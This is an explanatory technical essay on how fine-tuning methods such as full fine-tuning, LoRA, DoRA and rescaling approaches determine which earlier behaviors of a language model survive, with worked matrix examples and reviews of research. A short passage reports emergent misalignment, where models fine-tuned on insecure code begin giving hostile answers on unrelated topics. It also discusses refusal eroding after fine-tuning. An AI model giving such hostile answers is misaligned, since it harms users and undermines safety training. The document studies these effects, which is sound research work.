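# How the choice of fine-tuning method affects which earlier behaviors of a language model survive

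## Fine-tuning, weight updates and the behaviors at stake

Fine-tuning means further training an already trained neural network on new data, usually far less data than was used to train it originally. A company that wants a language model for its help desk, or for a certain kind of math problem, usually fine-tunes an existing model rather than training one from scratch. This can damage the model's earlier behaviors. Researchers have known since the 1980s that a network trained on one task and then on another tends to lose its ability to do the first, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

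Fine-tuning methods differ in which weight changes they allow. Full fine-tuning trains every weight of the model directly. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and adds a trained correction, which is the product of two thin matrices. DoRA is a variant of LoRA that trains the length of each weight column separately from its direction.

People mostly choose among these fine-tuning methods by how much computing they require. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, cut the number of trained parameters in GPT-3, which has 175 billion, by a factor of up to 10,000, and still matched or beat full fine-tuning on the new tasks. The effect of this choice on earlier behaviors is much less obvious. A model that refused to give instructions for a weapon might stop refusing after someone fine-tunes it to summarize meetings, and whether it does may depend on the fine-tuning method.

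### Training as a series of edits

A language model is a long sequence of layers. Most of the computation in a layer is multiplying a vector (a list of numbers that represents the text so far) by a weight matrix (a grid of trained numbers) to produce another vector.

Training fills in these grids in stages. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. Grammar, facts and much of the model's general skill come from here. The developer then trains the model to follow instructions and to give the answers people prefer, which includes refusing harmful requests. Later a user fine-tunes the result for a purpose of their own. For any one weight matrix the whole history is a sum:

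$$W_{\text{final}} = W_{\text{pretrained}} + \Delta W_{\text{instructions and safety}} + \Delta W_{\text{user}}$$

Each term after the first is an update, which is the matrix after a stage minus the matrix before it. Here, an earlier edit is any change made before the fine-tuning under study, from a whole course of safety training to the correction of a single fact.

The network multiplies by the sum of these terms, so a later update can cancel an earlier one by adding numbers of opposite sign. This also holds for LoRA. Although LoRA leaves the old weights frozen, the model processes text with the sum of those weights and the correction. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues, 2026) points out that freezing the weights does not by itself preserve the behavior.

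### What it means for a behavior to survive

A behavior survives if the model still shows it on the same test after fine-tuning. Losing the behavior is called forgetting. The test depends on the kind of behavior, and four kinds matter here.

General ability is the easiest to score. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) averages a model's results on three sets of common-sense and school-science questions unrelated to the new task. It also measures how well the model still predicts text like its pretraining data. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) uses six benchmarks, including tests of broad knowledge, instruction following and programming.

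Edited facts are a narrower kind of behavior. A developer can overwrite a single fact in a model, such as who holds an office, without retraining the whole model. To test whether such edits survive, an experimenter fine-tunes the edited model on something unrelated, then asks about each fact again, in the original wording and in paraphrase. The score is the share of edits that still hold.

To test refusal, experimenters send the model harmful requests and count either how often it complies or how often its answer is harmful. The two counts differ because a model can answer a dangerous question safely. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) scored the same fine-tuned models both ways and generally found more compliance than harm. Automatic judges also misread garbled answers. Fairness tests measure whether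 fine-tuning widens the gap in how the model treats different social groups.

The last kind of behavior is the absence of hostile or harmful answers. In emergent misalignment, some models trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, start giving such answers to questions about unrelated topics. The rate of bad answers is normally close to zero but may rise. Experimenters estimate it by asking the model open-ended questions far from the training data and having another model grade the replies.

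There is no strong reason to expect these four to change together. A single corrected fact may depend on a small change to a few weight matrices, while general ability depends on all of them.

### Directions in a weight matrix

To compare updates one needs a way of describing what a matrix does. Take a tiny one:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\-1&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix maps the input $(1,1)$ to $(3,-3)$, which is three times as long and points in a different direction. It maps $(1,-1)$ to $(1,1)$, which has the same length but also points in a different direction. The two inputs are perpendicular, and so are the two outputs. Every other input is a weighted sum of these two, so their outputs determine the matrix completely.

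Every matrix has a description of this kind, its singular value decomposition:

$$W = U\Sigma V^\top$$

The columns of $V$ are the special input directions, the columns of $U$ are the output directions that go with them, and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the stretching factors, or singular values. In the example the singular values are 3 and 1. After scaling all four directions to length one, the matrix is a sum of two simple pieces:

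$$W = 3\,u_1v_1^\top + 1\,u_2v_2^\top,\qquad v_1=u_2=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1),\quad v_2=u_1=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,-1)$$

Each piece takes the part of the input that lies along its $v$, multiplies it by its singular value, and outputs the result along its $u$. A real weight matrix has thousands of these pieces; vectors inside GPT-3, for example, have 12,288 entries. An update is also a matrix, so it has its own input directions, output directions and singular values.

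### Rank, norm and overlap

The **rank** of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. A rank-one update responds to one input direction and writes to one output direction, so it has no effect on inputs perpendicular to that input direction. With LoRA, the user sets a maximum rank for the update in advance, often between 8 and 64. In full fine-tuning, only the size of the matrix limits the rank.

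Rank is a crude count, since a singular value of 0.0001 adds as much to it as one of 100. **Effective rank** corrects for this. Divide each singular value by the total of them all to get shares $p_i$, and compute

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

For the matrix above, the shares are 3/4 and 1/4, and the effective rank is about 1.75. Equal singular values would give exactly 2. In practice, runs with the same nominal rank can have very different effective ranks. When Shuttleworth and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, with LoRA at a nominal rank of 768, the updates had an effective rank below 50 under one setting of the constant that scales the update and above 100 under another. Full fine-tuning gave an effective rank above 400.

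The **norm** of an update measures its size. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, or equivalently of the squared singular values. In the example, it is $\sqrt{10}\approx 3.16$. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, here 3. The two norms differ widely when an update has many singular values of similar size. For example, a hundred singular values of 1 give a Frobenius norm of 10 and a spectral norm of 1.

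**Subspace overlap** measures how far two sets of directions coincide. Suppose each set spans $k$ dimensions, and let $U$ and $V$ now stand for matrices whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two sets. Then

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\lVert U^\top V\rVert_F^2}{k}$$

The entries of $U^\top V$ are the cosines of the angles between the columns of $U$ and the columns of $V$. The overlap is 1 if the two subspaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. For two lines in a plane, it is the squared cosine of the angle between them, so the lines along $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ overlap by one half. Hu and colleagues use this measure to compare LoRA updates with one another and with the original weights, dividing by the smaller dimension when the subspaces differ in dimension.

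Some overlap between subspaces occurs by chance. Two random $k$-dimensional subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space overlap by $k/d$ on average, which is about 0.004 for 16 directions out of 4,096. A measured overlap of 0.05 is therefore more than ten times the chance level, though it looks negligible. Some researchers instead report the smallest angle between the subspaces, which is a different quantity. Two ten-dimensional subspaces that share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular have a smallest angle of zero, as identical subspaces do, but an overlap of only 0.1.

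### Three hypotheses about loss

Rank, norm and overlap each give a candidate answer to what decides how much an update destroys. The toy matrix shows how they can disagree. Suppose an earlier behavior depends on $W$ sending $(1,1)$ to $(3,-3)$, and consider two updates:

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

$P$ and $Q$ both have rank one and Frobenius norm 2. But $P$ sends $(1,1)$ to zero, so $W+P$ still produces $(3,-3)$ and preserves the behavior, while $W+Q$ produces $(5,-1)$. Even multiplying $P$ by a thousand wouldn't change this behavior, though it would ruin anything that relied on the input $(1,-1)$.

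One hypothesis is that updates acting in more directions disturb more of what the model had already learned. If so, forgetting should increase with LoRA rank and be worst under full fine-tuning. Marchetta and colleagues derive a similar result for a two-layer network that learns one artificial task and then a second through LoRA. Raising the rank improves performance on the second task only until the rank reaches the number of dimensions the task needs, but forgetting of the first task keeps increasing after that. They see the same qualitative pattern in small image classifiers, which are very different from a language model with safety training.

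Under the norm hypothesis, how much earlier behavior a model loses depends on the size of the weight update, measured by its norm. Two updates of equal size would then do equal damage whatever method produced them, and LoRA would protect old behavior only to the extent that it changes the weights less. A lower learning rate (the size of each training step) or an earlier stop would work just as well if it kept the update equally small. A higher-rank update can have a smaller norm: in one GPT-3 matrix with a Frobenius norm of 61.95, Hu and colleagues found that a rank-4 update had a norm of 6.91 and a rank-64 update only 3.57. The rank-64 update should cause more forgetting if the rank hypothesis is right and less if the norm hypothesis is. Hu and colleagues did not study forgetting, so their numbers don't show which hypothesis is right.

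Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether the norm of the weight change predicts forgetting, using a small network that first learned to classify both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing and then trained on digits alone. The spectral norm of the change accounted for 58% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, and the sum of absolute changes accounted for 34%, so the relationship is real but loose. They could not test the effect of rank because every update in their experiment had full rank.

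**Loss follows overlap.** On this view, whether an old behavior survives depends on whether the update acts on the directions that carry it. A rank-one update could abolish refusal if it acted on those directions, and a large, high-rank update could leave refusal intact if it did not. Of the three views, only this one readily explains why a single update might ruin one behavior and spare another, since an update has one rank and one norm but a different overlap with each behavior. *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (2026) gives a formula in which the damage along each old direction is the product of that direction's strength and its alignment with what the new task still has to learn. In a control that separated the two factors, alignment determined which directions the new task disturbed.

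The evidence on geometry is mixed. In *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, Steele (2026) also ties forgetting to the angle between the subspaces of successive tasks, but in the fitted law forgetting rises as the subspaces separate, the opposite of what the overlap hypothesis predicts. Steele attributes this to the experimental setting, where more diverse tasks were also easier to forget. In an image benchmark from the same paper, the plain correlation between angle and forgetting was negative (−0.51), as the overlap hypothesis predicts, and became positive only in a layer-by-layer analysis. These results make it hard to tell whether greater separation increases or reduces forgetting.

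The hypotheses are not mutually exclusive. A random subspace of $r$ dimensions out of $d$ captures, on average, a share $r/d$ of any fixed direction, so higher rank increases overlap by chance, and rank could predict forgetting for that reason alone. A full-rank update changes every direction to some degree, so its overlap with any direction is 1. A useful comparison has to use only the update's strongest directions or weight its directions by size.

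A competing predictor of forgetting is based on the model's outputs instead of its weights. This predictor, the KL divergence, measures how far the model's output probabilities on the new task have shifted from the original ones. Shenfeld and colleagues found that it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in language models. Later results are weaker. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), with six runs per combination of model and task, found a positive relation on one dataset and often a negative one on another. Even a perfect fit would not rule out the three hypotheses, since the form of the update may partly determine how far the outputs shift.

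### Comparing methods fairly

Studies of forgetting rarely vary the fine-tuning method alone. The data, learning rate, length of training and choice of layers also differ. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compare two widely cited proposals for safer LoRA training and find that they differ in the layers trained, the rank, the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, the harmful questions and the model that judged the answers. In their own five-pass runs, harmfulness generally rose over the first pass or two and then fell back, so the length of training alone can change a study's conclusion.

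Using the same learning rate does not solve the problem, because the methods need different rates. Hu and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each method and trained GPT-3 with LoRA at forty times the rate they used for full fine-tuning. *A Deafening Silence* (2026), a study of models trained on Korean text, ran its LoRA adapters at ten times the rate of full fine-tuning, so it warns against comparing the two groups directly. In the same study, a model trained at the adapters' rate without an adapter, and with its output layer frozen, had its prediction error on earlier material rise by 5.13 nats, against 0.06 with the adapter. Part of that gap comes from the adapter's limit on rank, but few people would run full fine-tuning at such a rate.

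It is better to compare methods at similar performance on the new task, because a method that has learned less will often have forgotten less, whatever form its update takes. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore train dozens of models under different settings and compare the best old-task score each method reaches at a given new-task score. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa to nearly equal accuracy on one language task, 87.5% with full fine-tuning and 86.8% to 87.4% with LoRA. LoRA still forgot less, so underfitting did not explain the difference in that case. But when they raised LoRA's learning rate, accuracy on the new task stayed about the same and LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning did.

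## What each method can and cannot change in a weight matrix

Two fine-tuning methods can destroy different earlier behaviors because one cannot make a certain change to a weight matrix, or because both can but training produces that change with only one of them. Algebra can show which changes a method can make, but we need experiments to find out which ones training produces.

*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats a method as a map from the parameters it trains to the weights it produces, and orders methods by the set of weights they can reach. The frozen model is at one end of this ordering and full fine-tuning is at the other. Full fine-tuning can reach any matrix that LoRA, DoRA or a rescaling method can reach, so it could in principle preserve everything that LoRA preserves. If it forgets more in practice, that is because nothing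 prevents training from producing a more destructive update.

A small example is enough to compare the methods. A model starts with a matrix that multiplies the first input by 3 and the second by 2. A developer then makes an edit, adding 1 in row 1, column 2:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\; W=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The first and second columns of $W$ are its outputs for the inputs $e_1=(1,0)$ and $e_2=(0,1)$. The edit changed the output for $e_2$ from $(0,2)$ to $(1,2)$, and the added 1 is the behavior that later fine-tuning could remove.

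### Full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning produces $W' = W + \Delta W$, where $\Delta W$ starts at zero and every entry can change freely. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, a common size in models with around 8 billion parameters, it trains 16,777,216 numbers, and $\Delta W$ can have any rank up to 4096.

Here are two of the updates it can make to the small matrix:

$$\Delta_{\text{erase}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta_{\text{spare}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\5&0\end{pmatrix}$$

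Both updates have rank one. The first has norm 1 and removes the edit completely by restoring the original matrix. The second has norm 5 and changes the output for $e_1$ from $(3,0)$ to $(3,5)$, but $e_2$ still gives $(1,2)$, so someone who tested only the edited behavior would see no damage.

### LoRA

LoRA replaces the free update with a product:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, $B$ has 4096 rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and 4096 columns. At rank 8, they contain 65,536 trained numbers, 1/256 as many as the full matrix. Hu and colleagues start $A$ at random values and $B$ at zero, so the product $BA$ is zero and training begins at $W$. The constant $\alpha$ scales the update.

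Different choices of the entries of $A$ and $B$ can give the same update. For example, doubling $B$ and halving $A$ leaves their product unchanged. By the formula in Li and colleagues, the updates of rank at most $r$ to an $m$ by $n$ matrix form a set of dimension $r(m+n-r)$, which is 65,472 here.

Write $a_i$ for the rows of $A$ and $b_i$ for the columns of $B$. The update then acts on an input $x$ as

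$$BAx = \sum_{i=1}^{r} b_i\,(a_i\cdot x)$$

Each row of $A$ picks out one direction in the input, and the matching column of $B$ determines what the update adds to the output for that direction. If $x$ is perpendicular to every row of $A$, the update does not change the output. At rank 8, these inputs form a subspace of at least 4,088 of the 4,096 dimensions, which could strongly protect earlier behavior.

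It isn't, because the edit may depend on one of the other eight. Both updates to the small matrix are LoRA updates of rank one. With $\alpha/r=1$, taking $B=(-1,0)^\top$ and $A=(0,1)$ gives $\Delta_{\text{erase}}$, while $B=(0,5)^\top$ and $A=(1,0)$ gives $\Delta_{\text{spare}}$. Whether the output for $e_2$ changes depends on the second entry of $A$, and LoRA puts no restriction on that entry. **Low rank limits how many directions an update can change. It does not limit which directions those are, or how large the change is.**

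In a real model, few inputs are exactly perpendicular to the rows of $A$. Eight random directions out of 4,096 capture about 0.2% of an unrelated input's squared length, or 4% of its length. The resulting change in the output is small if $B$ is small, but a large $B$ or a large $\alpha$ can make it large.

The starting values influence which directions training uses first. While $B$ is zero, the gradient for $A$ is also zero, so the first training step changes only $B$, and the update can respond only to the random directions already in $A$. Li and colleagues count $r(n-r)$ dimensions that the first step misses but later training can reach, or 32,704 of the 65,472 here. As $B$ grows, training turns $A$ toward inputs that matter for the new task. No term in the formula depends on earlier edits, so training avoids them only if the new data happen to lead it away from them.

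LoRA also does not fix the size of the update. *The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2025) measures size by the average squared entry, and calculates that if the entries of $B$ and $A$ are independent with mean zero, the expected average for $BA$ is $r$ times the product of the averages for $B$ and $A$. After scaling by $\alpha/r$, the norm of the update is therefore proportional to $1/\sqrt r$ at fixed $\alpha$, provided the entries of $B$ and $A$ keep the same typical size. This may partly explain why the rank-64 update in GPT-3 had a smaller norm than the rank-4 update. But the calculation predicts a fourfold drop and the actual drop was about twofold, and trained entries are unlikely to be independent.

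Hu and colleagues note that under Adam, the usual training algorithm, tuning $\alpha$ is roughly the same as tuning the learning rate. Li and colleagues state an exact version of this for LoRA+, a variant that trains $B$ at a higher learning rate than $A$. Under idealized Adam, with no weight decay or gradient clipping, LoRA+ passes through the same weights as plain LoRA with $\alpha$ multiplied by the ratio of the two rates. So two LoRA runs with the same rank and learning rate can still differ in norm if they use different values of $\alpha$.

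### When the stated rank is not the real limit

Some LoRA variants can make an update of higher rank than the $r$ set in the configuration file. They start $B$ and $A$ at nonzero values, such as the strongest pieces of $W$, and subtract the starting product $BA$ from the frozen matrix so that training still begins at $W$. The update is then the difference of two rank-$r$ products. Li and colleagues prove that its rank can reach $2r$ but never exceed it, whatever the starting values, so a run with a stated rank of 8 can make an update of rank 16.

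If a user merges each LoRA update into the weights before training the next one, the total change after $K$ rounds at rank $r$ can have rank up to $Kr$. Reaching full rank in a 4096 by 4096 matrix takes at least 512 rounds at rank 8, so the total change usually stays well below full rank in models that are fine-tuned a handful of times.

QLoRA is a more common exception. It saves memory by rounding the weights to a few bits and then training a LoRA update on the rounded copy. The final matrix differs from the original by the LoRA update plus the rounding error. The rounding error generally has a rank far above $r$, so subtracting the original weights from a merged QLoRA model does not give a low-rank matrix.

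The number of trained parameters is distinct from the rank of the update. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) describes RandLoRA, which adds up many fixed random low-rank matrices and trains only the factors that scale them, so the sum can have full rank with few trained parameters. Its designers wanted to know whether LoRA falls short of full fine-tuning because it trains too few parameters or because its updates have low rank. Experiments with LoRA alone can't separate these explanations, because raising the rank also adds trained parameters.

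### DoRA

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DoRA*, split each column of the weight matrix into its length and its direction. They train the lengths directly and use LoRA for the directions:

$$W' = m\,\frac{W+BA}{\lVert W+BA\rVert_c}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_c$ is the list of column lengths. The division turns every column into a unit vector, and $m$ then sets its length. The lengths in $m$ start at those of $W$, and $B$ starts at zero, so DoRA also starts at the original matrix. It trains one extra number per column, which brings the total to 69,632 trained numbers for the 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 8.

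Because DoRA contains a LoRA update and trains only 6% more numbers, it is easy to assume that its total change is also close to rank 8. It usually isn't. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix whose entries are the new column lengths in $m$ divided by the column lengths of $W+BA$. As Chang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating and Rotating*, point out, DoRA's result is just $(W+BA)D$, and so

$$\Delta W = W(D-I) + BAD$$

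The first term multiplies each column of the original matrix by its own factor and can have full rank. The second term has rank at most $r$.

Chang and colleagues support this with Weyl's inequality, but the form they use only bounds the singular values from above, which cannot show that any of them is nonzero. A different argument works. If $W$ has full rank $n$ and every diagonal entry of $D$ differs from 1, then $W(D-I)$ has rank $n$, because $D-I$ is invertible and multiplying by an invertible matrix preserves rank. Adding a matrix of rank at most $r$ can lower that rank by at most $r$, so the total change has rank at least $n-r$, or 4,088 out of 4,096 in the running case. If DoRA rescales only $q$ columns, the bound is $q-r$.

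Most of those singular values may be tiny, so effective rank is more informative. Chang and colleagues found that in DeBERTaV3, a small language model, DoRA spread its update over more directions than LoRA but fewer than full fine-tuning.

On the small matrix, DoRA starts with column lengths 3 and $\sqrt5\approx2.24$. Take the same $B$ and $A$ that produced $\Delta_{\text{erase}}$ under LoRA. The second column of $W+BA$ is now $(0,2)$, and DoRA stretches it back to length 2.24:

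$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&2.24\end{pmatrix}$$

Changing the direction alone removed the edit, so separating length from direction does not protect it. The rest of the output for $e_2$ has grown slightly, from 2 to 2.24, but if training also lowers the second length to 2, DoRA reproduces $\Delta_{\text{erase}}$ exactly.

DoRA can limit the norm of the change, though. With the other choice of $B$ and $A$, and the lengths still at their starting values, DoRA shrinks the first column from $(3,5)$ to about $(1.54, 2.57)$. The total change then has a norm of about 2.96 instead of 5. In general, a column that keeps its length can move by at most twice that length. This limit is very loose, and it no longer holds once DoRA trains the lengths. The evidence that it helps in practice is also weak. In an image-generation test, *DeLoRA* (2025) held DoRA's lengths fixed and found that the weights still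 diverged at high learning rates, if anything further than when the lengths were trained.

There is no obvious reason to define length by column, as Si, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *MAP*. They treat the whole matrix as one long vector with a single length. Their method needs two extra trained numbers per matrix, one to scale $W$ and one to scale the LoRA update. *BoRA* (2024) rescales the rows as well as the columns.

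That second design shows that rank can be a misleading measure of how much an update changes a matrix. Suppose training changes only the factor on $W$, from 1 to 1.01. The update is $0.01\,W$, which has the same rank as $W$, 4,096, even though training changed only one number. Every output of the matrix grows by 1% and keeps its direction.

### Methods that only rescale

IA3 and GAIN drop the additive part. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (Liu, Tam and colleagues, 2022) introduced IA3, which multiplies the model's intermediate outputs by trained factors at three places in each layer. Two of these, the keys and values, are in attention, the part of a layer that moves information between words. The third is the inner stage of the feed-forward part, which processes each word separately. All factors start at 1. If the keys have $d_k$ entries,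 the values $d_v$ and the inner stage $d_{\text{ff}}$, each layer needs $d_k+d_v+d_{\text{ff}}$ trained factors.

*Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes GAIN, which scales the input to the attention output matrix, the last matrix in the attention part. The larger GAIN-FFN also scales the input to the last matrix of the feed-forward part. The scaling factors again start at 1.

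After training, a user can fold the scaling factors into the weights. Scaling a matrix's outputs multiplies each row by its own factor, giving $SW$ with $S$ diagonal, and scaling its inputs does the same to each column, giving $WS$. Either way, a 4096 by 4096 matrix needs 4,096 trained numbers, a sixteenth of what LoRA uses at rank 8.

Rescaling column 2 of the small matrix by a factor $s$ turns $(1,2)$ into $(s,2s)$. The 1 disappears only if $s$ is zero, which also removes the 2. Similarly, rescaling row 1 to remove the 1 also removes the 3 beside it. A rescaling method can weaken this edit, but it can't remove it without changing other entries in the matrix.

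The same limit applies to learning. A zero entry stays zero under any rescaling, so a rescaling method cannot produce $\Delta_{\text{spare}}$ and could not have made the developer's edit. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only reweight features the model already has. How much this matters depends on the task. In few-shot tests with a 3-billion-parameter model, IA3 scored higher than full fine-tuning, so the limit does not always prevent useful learning.

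| Method | Matrix after training | Trained numbers (4096 × 4096, rank 8) | Highest possible rank of the change | Can it remove the example edit and nothing else? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | $W+\Delta W$ | 16,777,216 | 4,096 | Yes |
| LoRA | $W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ | 65,536 | 8 (from the usual start) | Yes |
| DoRA | $(W+BA)D$ | 69,632 | 4,096 | Yes |
| Rescaling one side | $SW$ or $WS$ | 4,096 | 4,096 | No |

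The rescaling methods train the fewest numbers, but their update, $W(S-I)$, has full rank whenever $W$ does and no scaling factor equals 1. Yao and colleagues report that the rescaling method GAIN causes less forgetting than LoRA. This suggests that rank alone doesn't decide how much a model forgets. If it did, rescaling would be about as harmful as full fine-tuning and much worse than LoRA.

The table covers only a single matrix. Users also choose which matrices to train, and no method changes a matrix that they leave out. Hu and colleagues, for instance, trained only attention matrices and froze the feed-forward ones. A behavior can still suffer, because a frozen matrix may receive different inputs from earlier layers.

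### Does rescaling protect the model's output space?

Yao and colleagues offer an algebraic explanation for why GAIN forgets less. The output space of a matrix is the set of all outputs it can produce, which are the weighted sums of its columns. They prove that multiplying each column by a positive factor leaves this space unchanged, and they argue that LoRA causes forgetting because $BA$ can add outputs from outside the original space.

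The proposition is true, but it does little to distinguish GAIN from LoRA, because the original output space usually contains every possible output vector already. Hu and colleagues observe that the weight matrices in these layers "typically have full-rank". The attention output matrix in GPT-2 Large, one of the models in the GAIN experiments, is 1280 by 1280. If it has full rank, its output space contains every vector with 1,280 entries, so no LoRA update can produce an output outside it. The feed-forward matrix that GAIN-FFN scales maps 5,120 inputs to 1,280 outputs, so at full rank its output space also contains every vector with 1,280 entries.

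The small matrix has full rank, so its output space is the whole plane. Applying $\Delta_{\text{erase}}$ removes the edit but leaves the output space unchanged.

The proposition would imply a difference between GAIN and LoRA for a matrix with more outputs than inputs, such as the one that expands 1,280 numbers to 5,120 at the start of the feed-forward part. The original outputs of that matrix span at most a quarter of the dimensions, and LoRA could add others, but neither version of GAIN changes that matrix.

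Yao and colleagues extend the guarantee to IA3, but this extension is wrong as well as weak, because IA3 scales the outputs of the key and value matrices, and so their rows, while the proposition only covers scaling columns. For example, a 2×2 matrix of ones can only produce multiples of $(1,1)$, but doubling its second row makes it produce multiples of $(1,2)$ instead. This problem doesn't arise if the matrix has full rank, but then the guarantee rules nothing out.

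If all scaling factors lie between $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$, both positive, then each singular value of the rescaled matrix is between $s_{\min}$ times and $s_{\max}$ times its original value. The norm of the update is also at most the norm of $W$ times the largest deviation of any factor from 1. In one GPT-2 Large run, the GAIN factors stayed between 0.94 and 1.06, so the norm of the update was at most 6% of the norm of the original matrix. LoRA has no such built-in limit. This difference concerns the norm of the update, not its output space.

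It also lasts only while the factors stay near 1, and the method does not keep them there. When Yao and colleagues raised the learning rate of GAIN-FFN tenfold, some factors became negative and others passed 3. Negative factors leave the output space unchanged, as positive ones do, but the model's prediction error on earlier kinds of text still rose 13.5% above its level before any fine-tuning. Yao and colleagues attribute this to unstable training and do not count it as the kind of forgetting LoRA causes. The distinction matters little to a user who needs the earlier behavior, and the result shows that preserving the output space isn't enough to preserve performance.

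Their corollary goes further and is false. It holds that positive diagonal scaling changes only the singular values of a matrix and leaves its singular vectors alone, so that the strongest input directions before and after overlap perfectly. The small matrix is a counterexample. Doubling its second row gives

$$SW=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\0&4\end{pmatrix}$$

The strongest input direction of $W$ is roughly $(0.88, 0.47)$. For $SW$ it lies along $(1,3)$, about 43 degrees away, and the overlap between the two is 0.53. Factors closer to 1 turn the direction less. With 0.94 on the first row and 1.06 on the second, it moves by about 4 degrees and the overlap is 0.995.

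Orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT), by contrast, multiplies $W$ by a rotation. Li and colleagues show that this leaves every singular value unchanged, however often a user merges and restarts. Preserving the singular values doesn't protect the edit either. Rotating the inputs of the small matrix by about 18 degrees changes the output for $e_2$ to $(0, 1.90)$, so the 1 is gone even though both singular values are the same.

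Measurements by Yao and colleagues also contradict their corollary. They trained GPT-2 Large on eight kinds of text in turn, then compared the ten strongest input directions of the attention output matrix in five layers with those of the original model. The corollary implies an overlap of exactly 1, but the measured overlap for the two GAIN versions ranged from 0.76 to 0.99. For LoRA at rank 8, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.73.

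Rescaling turned the strong directions less than LoRA did, which fits the overlap hypothesis. But it also changed the weights less, by an average of 10% to 14% of the original norm under the GAIN versions and 24% under LoRA, so the norm hypothesis fits equally well. DoRA was almost the same as LoRA on both measures, with a mean overlap of 0.56 against LoRA's 0.53 and a change of 23% of the original norm. The two were this close even though DoRA's total change can have a rank of up to 1,280 in these matrices, against 8 for LoRA.

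## How few dimensions fine-tuning needs

At rank 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers for a 4096 by 4096 matrix, and a rescaling method trains 4,096. Fine-tuning can work with far fewer trained numbers than either method uses. Experiments showing this inspired LoRA, but an update with only a few hundred trained numbers may still destroy much of a model's earlier behavior.

### Training inside a random subspace

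Think of all $D$ weights of a network as one point in a $D$-dimensional space. Ordinary training can move that point anywhere. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, confined it to a random slice of the space:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting weights, $P$ is a fixed random matrix with $D$ rows and $d$ columns, and $z$ is a list of $d$ numbers that starts at zero. Training changes only $z$, so the weights stay inside a $d$-dimensional slice through $\theta_0$ however long training runs.

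The experimenter then repeats the training with larger and larger $d$ until the network performs well. In a toy version, the network is a list of 1,000 numbers. The first hundred must sum to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. These ten conditions leave a 990-dimensional space of solutions. A random slice almost surely meets that space if it has ten dimensions but almost surely misses it if it has nine, so the problem's intrinsic dimension is 10, although all 1,000 numbers matter. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) builds a general definition on the same idea, the number of weights minus the dimension of the solution set.

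Real networks rarely reach zero error, so the method needs a cutoff. Li and colleagues accept a slice if training within it reaches 90% of the performance of ordinary training. They also tried measuring the dimension for 100%, but the result varied widely and was sometimes nearly as large as $D$. The last few percent of performance can require many more dimensions, which the usual 90% figures don't include.

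A classifier of handwritten digits with 199,210 weights needed about 750 dimensions. Across twenty such networks, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24 but the intrinsic dimension by a factor of only 1.33, so the extra weights mostly added redundant solutions. But when the experimenters gave the 50,000 training images random labels, a larger network of 959,610 weights needed 190,000 dimensions to memorize them. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they could show only that the intrinsic dimension was above 500,000. Whether the intrinsic dimension is low therefore depends on the network and the task.

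### A few hundred numbers for a language model

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the method to fine-tuning by setting $\theta_0$ to the pretrained weights. Storing $P$ for RoBERTa-Large at $d=1000$ would have taken 1.42 terabytes, so they used a structured random transform that computes $Pz$ without storing $P$. In their better version, some of the $d$ numbers set how strongly each layer changes.

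They tested two sizes of BERT and RoBERTa on two tasks. MRPC asks whether two sentences are paraphrases and has about 3,700 training examples. QQP asks whether two questions mean the same thing and has about 363,000. These are the dimensions at which each model reached 90% of its full fine-tuning score:

| Model | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
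| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

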